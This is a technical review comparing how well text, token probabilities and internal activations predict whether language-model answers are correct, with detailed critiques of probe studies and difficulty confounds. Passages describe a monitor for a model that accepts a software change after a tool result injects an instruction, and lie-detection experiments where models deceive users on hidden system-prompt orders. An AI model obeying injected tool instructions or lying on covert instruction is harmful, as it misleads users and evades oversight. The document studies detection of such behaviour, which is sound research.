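In some models, almost no signal remained after the controls. Carmichael treats a partial correlation of 0.15 or less as undetectable, because random probes and probes with too little training data score near or below that level. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.286, but Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.091 and 0.093. In Pythia, a family of models that share a training recipe, three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored between 0.100 and 0.106, while six with other designs scored between 0.21 and 0.38. With the stricter control, the five low-scoring models scored between −0.012 and 0.043. Nonlinear probes didn't recover the signal. One of the three low-scoring Pythia models scored 0.297 early in training but lost that signal later, even as it became better at predicting text.

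The study's evidence supports only a narrower version of its title's claim that architecture determines observability. Mistral 7B has the same layer count, head count and width as Llama 3.1 8B, yet scores 0.313, so training must matter too. Within Pythia, no other design has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't show which of the two matters. Carmichael acknowledges both points.

Correctness probes can still work on Llama despite these low scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe by Yuan and colleagues predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.811. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.87 on the instruction-tuned version of that model. Correctness may affect activations in ways that token-level loss doesn't, or these probes may mostly detect confidence. Neither study controlled for confidence, so we can't tell. Evaluators can check this on their own runs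 by including token-probability features in the baseline before they add activations.

Carmichael also tested whether his probes detect errors that confidence misses, letting each method flag 20% of cases on three sets of questions. In seven of nine combinations of model and question set, the errors caught only by the probe made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors. These results don't establish an advantage over chance, because random flags would also catch some errors that confidence misses, and he didn't compute that baseline for the question sets. If confidence catches 35% of errors, for example, flagging a random 20% of cases catches a fifth of the other 65%, which is 13% of all errors. He did compute the baseline for GPT-2's token-level errors, where random flags caught 13.0% and the probe 14.9%. On fluent falsehoods, which sound plausible but are untrue, the probes were close to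 guessing, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.568.

### An error signal in the first step

Yuan and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict correctness itself from the activations at the last token of each trace, using solutions to 100 maths problems. To find out how early the signal appears, they tested their method at different positions in 89 runs by Qwen2.5-3B. The AUROC was 0.800 at the last token of the full trace and 0.787 with activations from the first reasoning step alone. A classifier based on word counts from the text of the first step reached only 0.590.

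The paper concludes that the model detects its own errors from the start but that its text does not show them. When the model rated its confidence out of 5, its average rating was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

Several things make this conclusion less certain. With 89 runs, the 95% interval for the first-step score is 0.634 to 0.840, and the paper gives no interval for the gap between activations and text. It lists 200 runs for the comparison with text, but the probe's score there is the one from the 89-run test. It also doesn't explain why the full-trace score for the same model is 0.953 on 200 problems and 0.800 on these 89, a difference almost as large as the gap between activations and text.

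The gap may also reflect a weak text classifier. A classifier based on word counts can't detect whether a first step sets up the right equation, so its low score doesn't show that the information was missing from the text.

An early signal might also reflect only the difficulty of the problem. To check this, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and looked at the problems with both right and wrong solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B there were 18 such problems, and the probe's average error score was 0.481 for wrong solutions and 0.278 for correct ones, so the probe detects something about the individual solution. For the only reasoning model in the study, a version of Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, correct solutions had the higher average score. That difference was not statistically significant, although only 14 problems had mixed outcomes.

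### Why the researchers call the signal diagnostic

Yuan and colleagues call the signal diagnostic rather than causal because they tried four ways of using it to improve the model's answers, and none worked well.

- They removed the part of the activations that pointed in the probe's "error" direction while the model was writing. Depending on the strength, accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
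- They sampled up to 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions from the 3B model, 62% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
- They asked the model to revise its solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, and revising only the wrong ones raised it by 1.
- They copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. This lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two sets of activations lowered it to 0%.

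They compare the probe to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it.

The experiments show that these particular methods failed, but the signal may still play a causal role. Copying whole activation vectors changes far more than the error signal, so it could break the computation whether or not the signal matters. In another variant of the last experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. Those percentages would fit a test of 15 problems, so the gain may be two more correct answers. Sun and colleagues report modest but consistent gains from intervening only when a predictor flags a run as likely to fail.

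None of this affects how useful activations are to an evaluator, who only needs them to predict correctness. The second experiment is relevant to an evaluator because it doesn't alter the model's computation. It tests whether the probe can pick a correct solution from several to the same problem. The probe did barely better than random choice for the 3B model and slightly worse for the 7B model (70% against 72%).

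### Original computation or good reading

When activations predict correctness better than text features do, they may contain evidence of what happened in that particular run. Alternatively, the model may just be good at interpreting text, and would produce equally useful activations whenever it read the same text. Oldfield and colleagues designed their study of replayed runs to distinguish between these explanations.

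In the main task, a user describes a personal conflict, asks whether the author was in the wrong, and hints at an answer. The model replies with one of two letters and no written reasoning. When the model gives the hinted answer, the monitor predicts whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor therefore predicts reliance on a hint, not correctness. Because the monitors are small trainable additions to the model, they can use activations from every layer and every earlier token, unlike a linear probe on one layer. They become active only after the model answers.

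The researchers trained a separate monitor on each of four versions of the exchange:

- *Original*: the same tokens in the same format as in the run.
- *System prompted*: the same exchange after an added note that it is a replay.
- *Serialized*: the same words packed into a single user message, with tags to show who wrote what.
- *Paraphrased*: the user's text reworded by another model.

Every monitor had to predict the label from the original run. The system-prompted and serialized versions keep the words but change the model's activations, so monitors trained on these versions have no access to the original computation. If they do as well as the original monitor, the advantage comes from how well the model reads the text.

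The researchers first checked that such monitors can use information that isn't in the text. They either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, and the monitors learned to tell which. They then ran the main comparison five times with different splits of the data. The table gives the average AUROC of the original monitor and how far each alternative fell below it.

| Model | Original | System prompted | Serialized | Paraphrased | Answer probabilities only |
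|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.084 | −0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | −0.022 | −0.014 | −0.074 | −0.013 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.98 | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.067 | −0.043 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.97 | −0.012 | −0.009 | −0.102 | −0.022 |

After a change of context, the better of the two versions with unchanged words kept 97% to 99% of the original monitor's advantage over the guessing level of 0.5. The paraphrased version kept 78% to 86%. On this task, then, activations help mostly because the model reads the exchange well.

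The original computation seems to add a little. The 95% intervals for its lead over the alternatives exclude zero for three of the four models. For the fourth, Gemma 4 12B, the intervals include zero for the two alternatives that leave the words unchanged. The five repetitions split the same data differently, so they aren't independent and the intervals are probably too narrow.

In a second task, models decided whether to accept a software change after a tool returned an instruction to accept it. The monitor predicted whether the model would have rejected the change without that instruction. For Qwen3-14B, the original monitor scored 0.94, the system-prompted one 0.93, the serialized one 0.91 and the paraphrased one 0.88. The serialized version also left out the model's instructions for using the tool, which may explain part of its larger loss.

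The last column of the table shows how well an evaluator could do with token probabilities. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers. It assumes that a model with only a slight preference for the hinted answer would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. The score did well on the hint task. On the software task, it reached only 0.56 for Qwen3-14B but 0.82 for Gemma 4 12B, slightly above the original monitor's 0.80. How much activations add to probabilities can therefore vary widely between models, even on the same task.

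The original computation also matters more for some examples than the averages suggest. In about 170 of 985 test examples for Qwen3-14B, paraphrasing the user's text changed the answer the model gave without a hint, and so changed the label. Every predictor did worse on such examples. The answer probabilities lost the most, with AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the other examples. The original monitors had the highest average for every model, often with a larger lead than on the full test set. In these cases, the model was probably close to giving a different answer, so small details of the computation decided the outcome. The same may be true of questions that a model gets right in some runs and wrong in others, but the study didn't test correctness.

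All the monitors used the model that had produced the answer, so the results don't show whether a different model could read the text equally well. On predicting correctness, Oldfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ashuach and colleagues gave a model only a description of the nouns and entities in a question. The activations from that description still predicted fairly well whether the model would answer the original question correctly. A probe can therefore get much of its score from the question's subject matter, without any evidence from the run that produced the answer.

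### Small readers of text and of activations

Li and Zhu compared activations with text for predicting correctness, and ranked only solutions to the same problem. Their reader is a small neural network with about two million weights, not a linear predictor. It receives the activations at the end of each reasoning step and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K:

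| What the reader receives | AUROC within each problem | Correct when choosing one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 0.519 | 82.2% |
| Activations at the last step, final layer | 0.691 | 86.1% |
| Activations at every step, final layer | 0.714 | 86.3% |
| Activations at every step, top four layers | 0.724 | 86.9% |
| Text and activations from the top four layers | 0.707 | 86.2% |

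Adding activations to the text raises the AUROC from 0.519 to 0.707. Text adds nothing to activations, which score 0.724 alone. The small drop to 0.707 when text is added is within the variation between training runs.

However, the text reader was at a severe disadvantage. It was about the same size as the activation reader, but it had to learn language and arithmetic from scratch, using solutions to 500 problems, while the activations came from a model that had already learned both from a vast amount of text. A much larger text reader, with seven billion weights and trained to grade mathematics, did about as well as the activation reader on GSM8K and better on harder problems. So the text contains evidence of correctness, but a small reader can't extract it.

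The activation reader's practical advantage is that it reuses numbers the model has already computed and needs roughly a hundred thousand times less computation per solution than the large text reader. Its scores also don't depend much on its design. When Li and Zhu replaced it with a simpler network that processes each step separately and averages the results, the scores were similar. A linear predictor might therefore come close too, but they didn't test one.

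### Which layer and which token

The upper layers are probably the best choice for evaluators who can store activations from only a few layers. Li and Zhu found evidence of correctness in many layers, usually strongest in the upper ones, and the final layer did nearly as well as the best. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, features from the end of the reasoning scored 0.83 on average across layers and 0.87 at the best one, layer 29. Choosing the best layer would therefore have added only 0.04 to the average, and part of that gain comes from picking the highest of many scores. Yuan and colleagues found the signal 70% to 85% of the way up the model, although their selection procedure chose layer 16 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B.

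Studies disagree about how early in a model's reasoning the signal of correctness appears. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) applied linear probes to the final layer at different points in the reasoning and found a strong signal after only four tokens. Sun and colleagues found little signal until the last steps.

| Study | Model and questions | AUROC early in the run | AUROC later in the run |
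|---|---|---|---|
| David | Qwen3-8B, MATH | 0.84 after four tokens | About 0.8 after 100 tokens |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 0.79 from the first step | 0.80 at the last token |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 0.63 from the first two steps | 0.83 from the last step and the point just before the answer |

Differences in question difficulty could explain much of the conflict. David used 750 easy and 750 hard questions, and the model got 85.1% of the easy ones right but only 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting correctness from a question's group alone would already give an AUROC of 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 for easy questions and 0.72 for hard ones, lower than the 0.84 for both together. GSM8K's school-level problems probably vary less in difficulty, so an early probe would have less to detect.

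Unfinished runs may also have raised the early probe's score. David stopped every run at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 runs reached that limit. The paper doesn't explain how it graded runs that hit the limit before giving an answer. If they counted as wrong, the probe may partly have predicted which questions would need long reasoning. Simple measures of length and uncertainty don't account for the early score, though. A predictor that combined next-token entropy with the number of tokens so far scored at most 0.59 at eight tokens, more than 0.21 below the probe.

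Scores from different positions can also come from different sets of runs. In David's data, the probe's score declined at later positions because runs on the easier questions had already finished, leaving a smaller, harder set.

Activations from the end of a run seem to predict correctness better than those from the whole run when only solutions to the same problem are ranked, so that differences in problem difficulty can't help. Li and Zhu again ranked solutions this way, using two sizes of Qwen3 that write a long reasoning trace before their answer. With activations from the whole run, the AUROC was 0.669 for the 1.7B model and 0.672 for the 4B model. With activations from only the answer section after the trace, it rose to 0.736 and 0.884. They suggest that activations in the middle of the reasoning may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. If so, a predictor that uses the whole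 run has to distinguish corrected mistakes from remaining ones, and leaving out the earlier activations makes prediction easier.

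## Separating a hard question from a failed run

Most test sets mix easy and hard questions, so a predictor can get a high AUROC by giving higher scores to runs on easy questions, without detecting what went right or wrong in any run. Signs of difficulty, such as a long trace or low token probabilities, can appear at every access level. If AUROC rises with access, the extra access may only have helped the evaluator judge how hard the question is. This is one reason Algaba and colleagues' results depended on whether the reader saw the prompt.

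### Twenty runs on two questions

Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A predictor based only on which question was asked scores every run on the easy question 1 and every run on the hard question 0. Pairing each of the ten correct runs with each of the ten wrong runs gives 100 pairs.

| Correct run from | Wrong run from | Pairs | Higher score | Credit |
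|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Correct run | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Wrong run | 0 |

The AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Every pair within a question is a tie, so the AUROC within each question is 0.5. If the success rates on the two questions are *p* and 1 − *p*, the predictor's overall AUROC is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*, so rates of 70% and 30% would still give 0.70.

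Only 18 of the 100 pairs compare runs on the same question. A predictor that also ordered all of those correctly would score 0.99, a gain of just 0.09. The share of such pairs is far smaller in a larger study. In the earlier invented example, with 250 questions and four runs each, at most 900 of the 240,000 pairs could come from the same question. Information about a run can also help to order runs on different questions, but the overall AUROC doesn't show whether it did.

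*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to introduce two measures. The *within-question AUROC* is the average of the AUROCs computed separately for each question that has both correct and wrong runs. The *cross-question C-index* measures how often, between two questions with different success rates, the one with the higher rate also has the higher average score. The predictor in the example gets 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second.

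The study applied both measures to token probabilities from five open-weight models on competition maths and GPQA Diamond. It tried four ways of turning the probabilities into a confidence score, each averaged over the whole run. In all 20 combinations of model and score, confidence was better at separating hard questions from easy ones than at separating correct runs from failed runs on the same question. For gpt-oss-20b, all four scores were close to chance at the second task. The comparison favours the first task, because averaging a question's score over many runs removes noise, while a within-question comparison has to rank single runs. However, information about difficulty appeared early in the run, while the weaker information about the individual answer was mostly near the end.

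A probe that can use the whole trace may still get most of its score from differences between questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe at the last token before the answer on four sets of factual questions, with ten runs per question. For Qwen3-14B, the overall AUROC was as high as 0.913 on one set, but the within-question AUROC was 0.650. The within-question AUROC for Ministral-3-8B was 0.637. Counting how often each answer came up across the runs separated right from wrong answers at least as well as the probe did.

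### Predictions made before the model writes anything

Activations at the last token of the prompt are the same for every run on that prompt, so a probe on them gives all of those runs the same score. Its within-question AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, however high its overall AUROC is. Probes at this position show how well a predictor can do by recognising the question.

A model's activations before it starts answering can predict much of whether the answer will be correct. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, had a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 write a program for each of 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, which grades programs with unit tests. The model passed 40.1% of the tasks on its first attempt. A logistic regression on the activations at the last prompt token predicted which tasks it would pass with an AUROC of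 0.881.

He then checked whether the probe was only measuring the length of the task description, and found that it was detecting more than that. For each of the 2,560 activation values, he fitted a straight line that predicts the value from the prompt's length and subtracted the prediction. The probe scored 0.842 on what remained. Length alone scored 0.657, and three nonlinear models that used length did no better.

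But length is only a small part of difficulty. The tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco didn't test how well the tier alone predicts success. He also capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens. If some programs failed because they hit the cap, the probe may have partly predicted which tasks need long programs.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared similar probes with predictors that use only the question's words or its length. These are some of their AUROCs:

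| Model and task | What counts as success | Activations | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | One answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | One answer | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b at low effort, maths | Majority of five answers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b at high effort, maths | Majority of five answers | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | Any of five answers | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

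In the last row, a weighted count of the words in the task description does almost as well as the probe. An evaluator who reported only the 0.91 would give a very different impression.

In the last three rows, success depends on five answers to the same question rather than on a single run. This suits the researchers' aim of estimating how well a model will do on a question before running it.

They conclude that success becomes harder to predict from these activations when the model reasons for longer, because the average AUROC for gpt-oss-20b falls from 0.78 to 0.64. Most of that fall comes from 30 questions from the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, where the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.38. The model got only two of these wrong at high effort, so the lower figure depends on where those two questions happened to rank. On MATH, which has 5,000 test questions, the AUROC did not fall. Their best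 evidence for a decline is a larger set of questions from the AMC, another maths competition, where the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Some decline would make sense, because longer reasoning leaves more for the model to get right or wrong after it has read the question.

The AMC questions also come with difficulty ratings that their compilers calculated from students' results. Probes predicted these ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Yet at every effort setting of gpt-oss-20b, probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. An evaluator who adjusts for human ratings will remove only part of the effect of difficulty, because the questions that are hard for people are not always the ones that are hard for models.

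How well a question's wording shows its difficulty varies with the subject. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own device, includes a classifier that reads only the question. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, but 0.53 on medical exam questions, where a correct answer depends on knowing a particular fact.

### Predicting one model's answers from another's activations

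A probe on the question may reflect something that any capable model would notice, such as an obscure topic. It may also reflect something about this particular model, such as whether it has found the fact it needs. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, describe a model's activations *h* at the end of the question as a combination of the two:

*h* ≈ *z*(public) ⊕ *z*(private)

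The public part consists of features of the question that other models can also compute, while the private part consists of internal states specific to the model that help predict whether it will be right.

A model's activations may hold private information about whether its answers are correct, meaning information that another model's activations lack. One experiment tested for this by training two probes on labels of whether a target model's answers were correct. The first probe read the target's own activations, and the second read a different model's activations on the same question. If the target's activations hold useful private information, the first probe should do better.

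The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in turn as the target, and an embedding model as an outside reader. Three datasets tested factual knowledge without supporting documents, and two tested maths. The probes were logistic regressions on every fifth layer.

Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave almost no advantage over other models' activations in predicting whether its answers were correct, and in maths they gave none. On factual questions, only Gemma's own activations gave an advantage. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so the advantage could simply mean that Gemma represents questions better.

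Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding private information. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. If Gemma can recall a fact, Llama probably can too, so signs that Gemma will succeed also predict Llama's success. A probe on Gemma's activations can then predict Llama's correctness as well as a probe on Llama's own activations, even if both models have private information.

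They therefore repeated the comparison on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They kept the probes they had trained on all questions. On the disagreements, the target is right exactly when the other model is wrong, so an outside probe trained only on them could learn to detect the other model's success and predict the opposite.

The table shows how much better the target's own activations predicted correctness than the best other model's activations did, using the best layer for each. The ranges cover four targets because the researchers later added the larger Qwen3-32B.

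| Dataset | Lead on all questions | Lead where the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | −0.011 to +0.011 | +0.005 to +0.065 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | −0.007 to +0.031 | +0.012 to +0.081 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | −0.012 to +0.024 | +0.031 to +0.045 |
| MATH | −0.016 to +0.004 | −0.007 to +0.011 |
| GSM1K (school maths) | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to +0.015 |

On factual questions, every target model's own activations now predicted correctness better than other models' activations did, though the difference was not always statistically significant. On MATH there was still no clear difference, and on GSM1K other models' activations usually did better. The GSM1K figures are the least certain because the original three models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions there. The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew in later layers, which the researchers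 think fits with models retrieving facts from memory.

Ashuach and colleagues consider the objection that correctness is simply harder to predict on questions where models disagree. They reply that this would lower the performance of both kinds of probe equally, but the outside probes' performance fell much more.

The size of the lead is harder to interpret. The lead was largest for Gemma on TriviaQA, where the paper's figures imply an AUROC of about 0.56 with Gemma's own activations and 0.48 with the best other model's, so even the better probe did little better than guessing. The outside probe may also have been at a disadvantage. From the full set of questions, it could learn that Gemma is usually right when the other model is likely to be right, and on the disagreements that rule gives the wrong prediction. The lead would still be evidence that private information exists, but part of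 it would come from the outside probe's mistakes rather than from extra information in Gemma's activations.

In the earlier experiment, where the model was given only a question's names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the three factual datasets and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K, where the problems use everyday words, the probes' AUROC fell to about 0.49.

For maths questions, an evaluator could estimate difficulty about as well from another open-weight model as from the target's activations. Every probe used only the question, so the experiment doesn't show what activations from later in the run would add.

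### Forty-eight tokens into the reasoning

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examined activations from after the model had begun reasoning. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times. The model in this study had 2.6 billion weights and used its 48 layers four times per token. It answered artificial logic puzzles, which give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It answered each puzzle four times.

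At first he used everything up to the line that announces the final answer. But 56% of the answers in one set stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer rather than predicting one. He then kept only the first 48 tokens of each answer and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion.

On the first set of puzzles, 412 held-out answers remained, 45 of them wrong. A predictor using the average and lowest log-probability of the 48 tokens scored 0.515, barely better than guessing. One using the activations scored 0.758, a gain of 0.243. A word-count classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 0.641, so the activations' gain over it was 0.118, about half as large.

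Neither baseline included a direct measure of difficulty. The puzzle generator sets one, proof depth, which is the number of rules a solution has to apply. Proof depth and prompt length together scored 0.686, higher than the word counts. Kirin made this comparison after seeing his first result, so he generated 1,164 new puzzles and fixed the analysis in advance. For the new puzzles, he added six facts about the question to the baseline, including proof depth and prompt length.

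| Puzzles | Baseline | Gain from activations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Token log-probabilities | 0.243 | 0.129 to 0.365 |
| First set | Word counts from the prompt and 48 tokens | 0.118 | 0.032 to 0.206 |
| First set | Token log-probabilities, proof depth and prompt length | 0.073 | −0.014 to 0.162 |
| Second set | Token log-probabilities | 0.153 | 0.047 to 0.259 |
| Second set | Token log-probabilities and six facts about the question | 0.053 | −0.006 to 0.109 |

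The last gain is about a third of the one above it, and Kirin calls it unresolved. Its interval excluded zero in 16 of the 31 ways he had the software divide the questions into folds. The baseline is also stronger than a practical one, because one of the six facts it uses is which option is correct.

He then compared correct and wrong answers to the same puzzle, so that differences in difficulty between puzzles couldn't help the predictions. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, with an interval of 64% to 83%. Log-probabilities and the facts about the question did so in 52%. On the first set, the probe was right in 68% of 209 pairs. The activations therefore contained some information about the individual run.

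The probe may have been detecting haste. In 78% of the mixed pairs from the second set, the wrong answer came sooner than the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others, so its score seems to depend mostly on early signs that the model is about to answer too quickly. The same signs were visible in the text, since a word-count classifier was right in 75% of the 73 held-out pairs.

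The within-question result may not hold elsewhere. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on the maths problems of GSM8K and in 57% on another version of the same model, but both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance.

### Three checks

The evaluator first fits a baseline predictor on the question alone, then adds material from the run and measures the gain. The baseline should include the question's words, length, topic and any difficulty rating. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how well a crude label can predict success. Its questions fall into three categories with success rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%. Once the baseline included the category, a probe on activations added at most about three percentage points of accuracy, which was within the variation between folds.

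An evaluator who has the weights can add the activations at the last prompt token to the baseline, so that it also reflects how the model represents the question. When Kirin did this on his second set, activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning still improved on the baseline by 0.049, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.089.

The strongest baseline is the model's actual success rate on the question, but it has to be measured on a separate batch of runs. If the evaluator instead scored each run by the success rate of the other nine, the wrong run on the easy question in the example would get 9/9 and each correct run 8/9. The baseline would then rank the wrong run above every correct one.

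The baseline features also need to keep enough weight during fitting to affect the probe's predictions. In his early versions, Kirin put 24,576 activation values and a handful of surface features through a method that compresses many features into a few. The surface features ended up with almost no weight, and the combined probe scored as if they weren't there. He later compressed only the activations.

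If the dataset has difficulty levels, the evaluator can also compare predictors within each level. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for three models on the five levels of MATH, comparing a probe on activations with a language model that judges the solutions. The probe led in all 15 cases, by 0.021 to 0.188, but the paper gives no confidence intervals for the separate levels. Questions on the same level can still differ a lot in difficulty, so this is a weaker control than comparing runs on the same question.

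The evaluator gives the question to a second model and trains a probe on its activations to predict whether the first model's answer is correct. If this probe predicts as well as one trained on the first model's own activations, the signal is public. The evaluator should try several models and report results separately for questions on which the models disagree, since a private signal can be missed when they agree.

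The same test works for a complete run, with the second model reading the question, the trace and the answer. This goes further than replaying the run in a changed format, because the second model shares no weights with the model that wrote the text. If the second model's activations predict correctness equally well, the evaluator doesn't need access to the first model's activations, although a good score could still come from the question.

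A **within-question comparison** is the only one of these checks that holds difficulty exactly constant. It pairs each correct run with each incorrect run on the same question. Zhou and colleagues give every question equal weight in their average, while Kirin gives every pair equal weight. This choice can affect the result when some questions have more pairs than others. With eight runs per question, a four-to-four split gives 16 pairs and a seven-to-one split gives seven.

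A probe trained on all the runs together may do badly on this test because it has learned mostly about difficulty. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, addresses this by subtracting each problem's average activations across all attempts and fitting the probe on what is left. This removes anything common to all the attempts, including most signs of difficulty. The researchers choose the layer using the same scores they report, which inflates the result. The subtraction also requires several runs on each new question, so the method can show that run-level information exists but can't score a single run by itself.

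A within-question comparison discards a lot of data. Kirin's 1,164 puzzles gave only 73 held-out pairs, from 43 questions. The comparison also leaves out every question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, so it can't show how well a predictor would detect errors on questions the model can't answer.

Question difficulty can't explain a score above 0.5 on this test, but other shortcuts might. Runs on the same question can differ in length, format and, as with the logic puzzles, how early the answer appears. An evaluator can add these features to the baseline and repeat the comparison.

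### When difficulty is a legitimate signal

Some decisions depend on the question and not on any particular run. One is which model should answer it. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among five options: two models with seven billion weights, and gpt-oss-20b at three levels of effort. For each question they picked the option with the highest value of

*p* − *λc*

Here *p* is the probe's estimate that the option will succeed, *c* is its typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets how much cost matters.

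On MATH, sending every question to gpt-oss-20b at high effort got 92.0% right for about $40. Routing with one setting of *λ* got 92.1% right for about $12.56, including the cost of having each model read the question. On GSM8K, the best choice was a small maths model alone. It got 94.5% right for about a fifth of the cost of gpt-oss-20b at high effort, which got 94.4%. Lugoloobi and colleagues computed these results for a range of *λ* on the test questions, whereas a user would have to choose a value in advance.

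Another such decision is how many answers to sample. Zhou and colleagues used token probabilities from early in the run to decide how many more runs a question needed, and probabilities from near the end to weight the votes between answers. Their method got 79.54% right and generated 82.4% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 256 runs on every question, which got 78.71% right.

Difficulty also helps show how far to trust an answer. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence differed from its success rate by 53 percentage points on average. The probe by Xi and colleagues differed by 1.4 points, though they had trained it on a different dataset. When they used the probe to choose among several answers to one question, it did about as well as a majority vote.

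## How the reader, the amount of data and the domain change the result

Even when the evaluator holds question difficulty constant, the measured value of an access level depends on the reader, the number of graded runs used to fit the reader, and the kind of question tested. In their study of audits, Goyal and colleagues scored every combination of access level, amount of data and reader size. Their language-model task was detecting lies rather than predicting correctness, and they used small neural networks as readers instead of linear predictors.

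### Lies by four models

The four open-weight models were Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion weights), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion). Their replies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest answers. In the main set, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A system prompt hidden from the user tells the model to be truthful or to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

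Every lie in this set is therefore a wrong answer and every honest reply a right one, but the models gave the wrong answers on instruction. An instruction to deceive may be much easier to detect from activations than an honest mistake, so the scores below are a poor guide to how well activations predict ordinary errors.

Each level included everything from the levels below it. The lowest gave the reader the lengths of the question and the reply, along with word counts from each, compressed to 128 numbers per text. The next added eight summaries of the token probabilities, such as the average and the minimum. Six further levels added activations, starting near the model's output, 97% of the way through its layers, and ending at 20%. Each set of activations was averaged over the reply and compressed to 256 numbers.

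The researchers used between 100 and 3,000 transcripts, each a question with one reply, and kept all transcripts about one statement on the same side of the split. Each level had its own network, with between 1,186 and 30,000 weights. They fitted every combination 64 times, with eight draws of the data and eight random starting points for each. These are the average AUROCs for the largest networks:

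| Model | Transcripts | Text | Adding token probabilities | Adding the first hidden level | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100 | 0.614 | 0.691 | 0.849 | 0.896 |
| Mistral | 3,000 | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma | 100 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.930 | 0.937 |
| Gemma | 3,000 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama | 100 | 0.688 | 0.728 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| Llama | 3,000 | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
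| Qwen | 100 | 0.697 | 0.701 | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 3,000 | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

With 100 transcripts, the text of Mistral's replies looks almost useless, but with 3,000 the same kind of reader scores 0.798 using it. Mistral's first hidden level adds about twice as much as the token probabilities do with 100 transcripts, but with 3,000 the probabilities add slightly more.

Averaged over the four models, the gap between text alone and the first hidden level shrank from 0.226 with 100 transcripts to 0.179 with 300, 0.145 with 1,000 and 0.118 with 3,000, and it was still shrinking at the largest sample size. For Mistral and Llama, the 1,800-transcript samples already covered every training statement, so larger samples only added more replies about the same statements. New statements might have narrowed the gap further.

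Part of the gap may also come from the system prompt, which the text reader never saw but the researchers included when they replayed the transcripts to record probabilities and activations. Higher levels of access could therefore reveal the instruction to deceive. The same problem arises when an evaluator can't see the question but can see a trace that repeats it.

### Trading access against data

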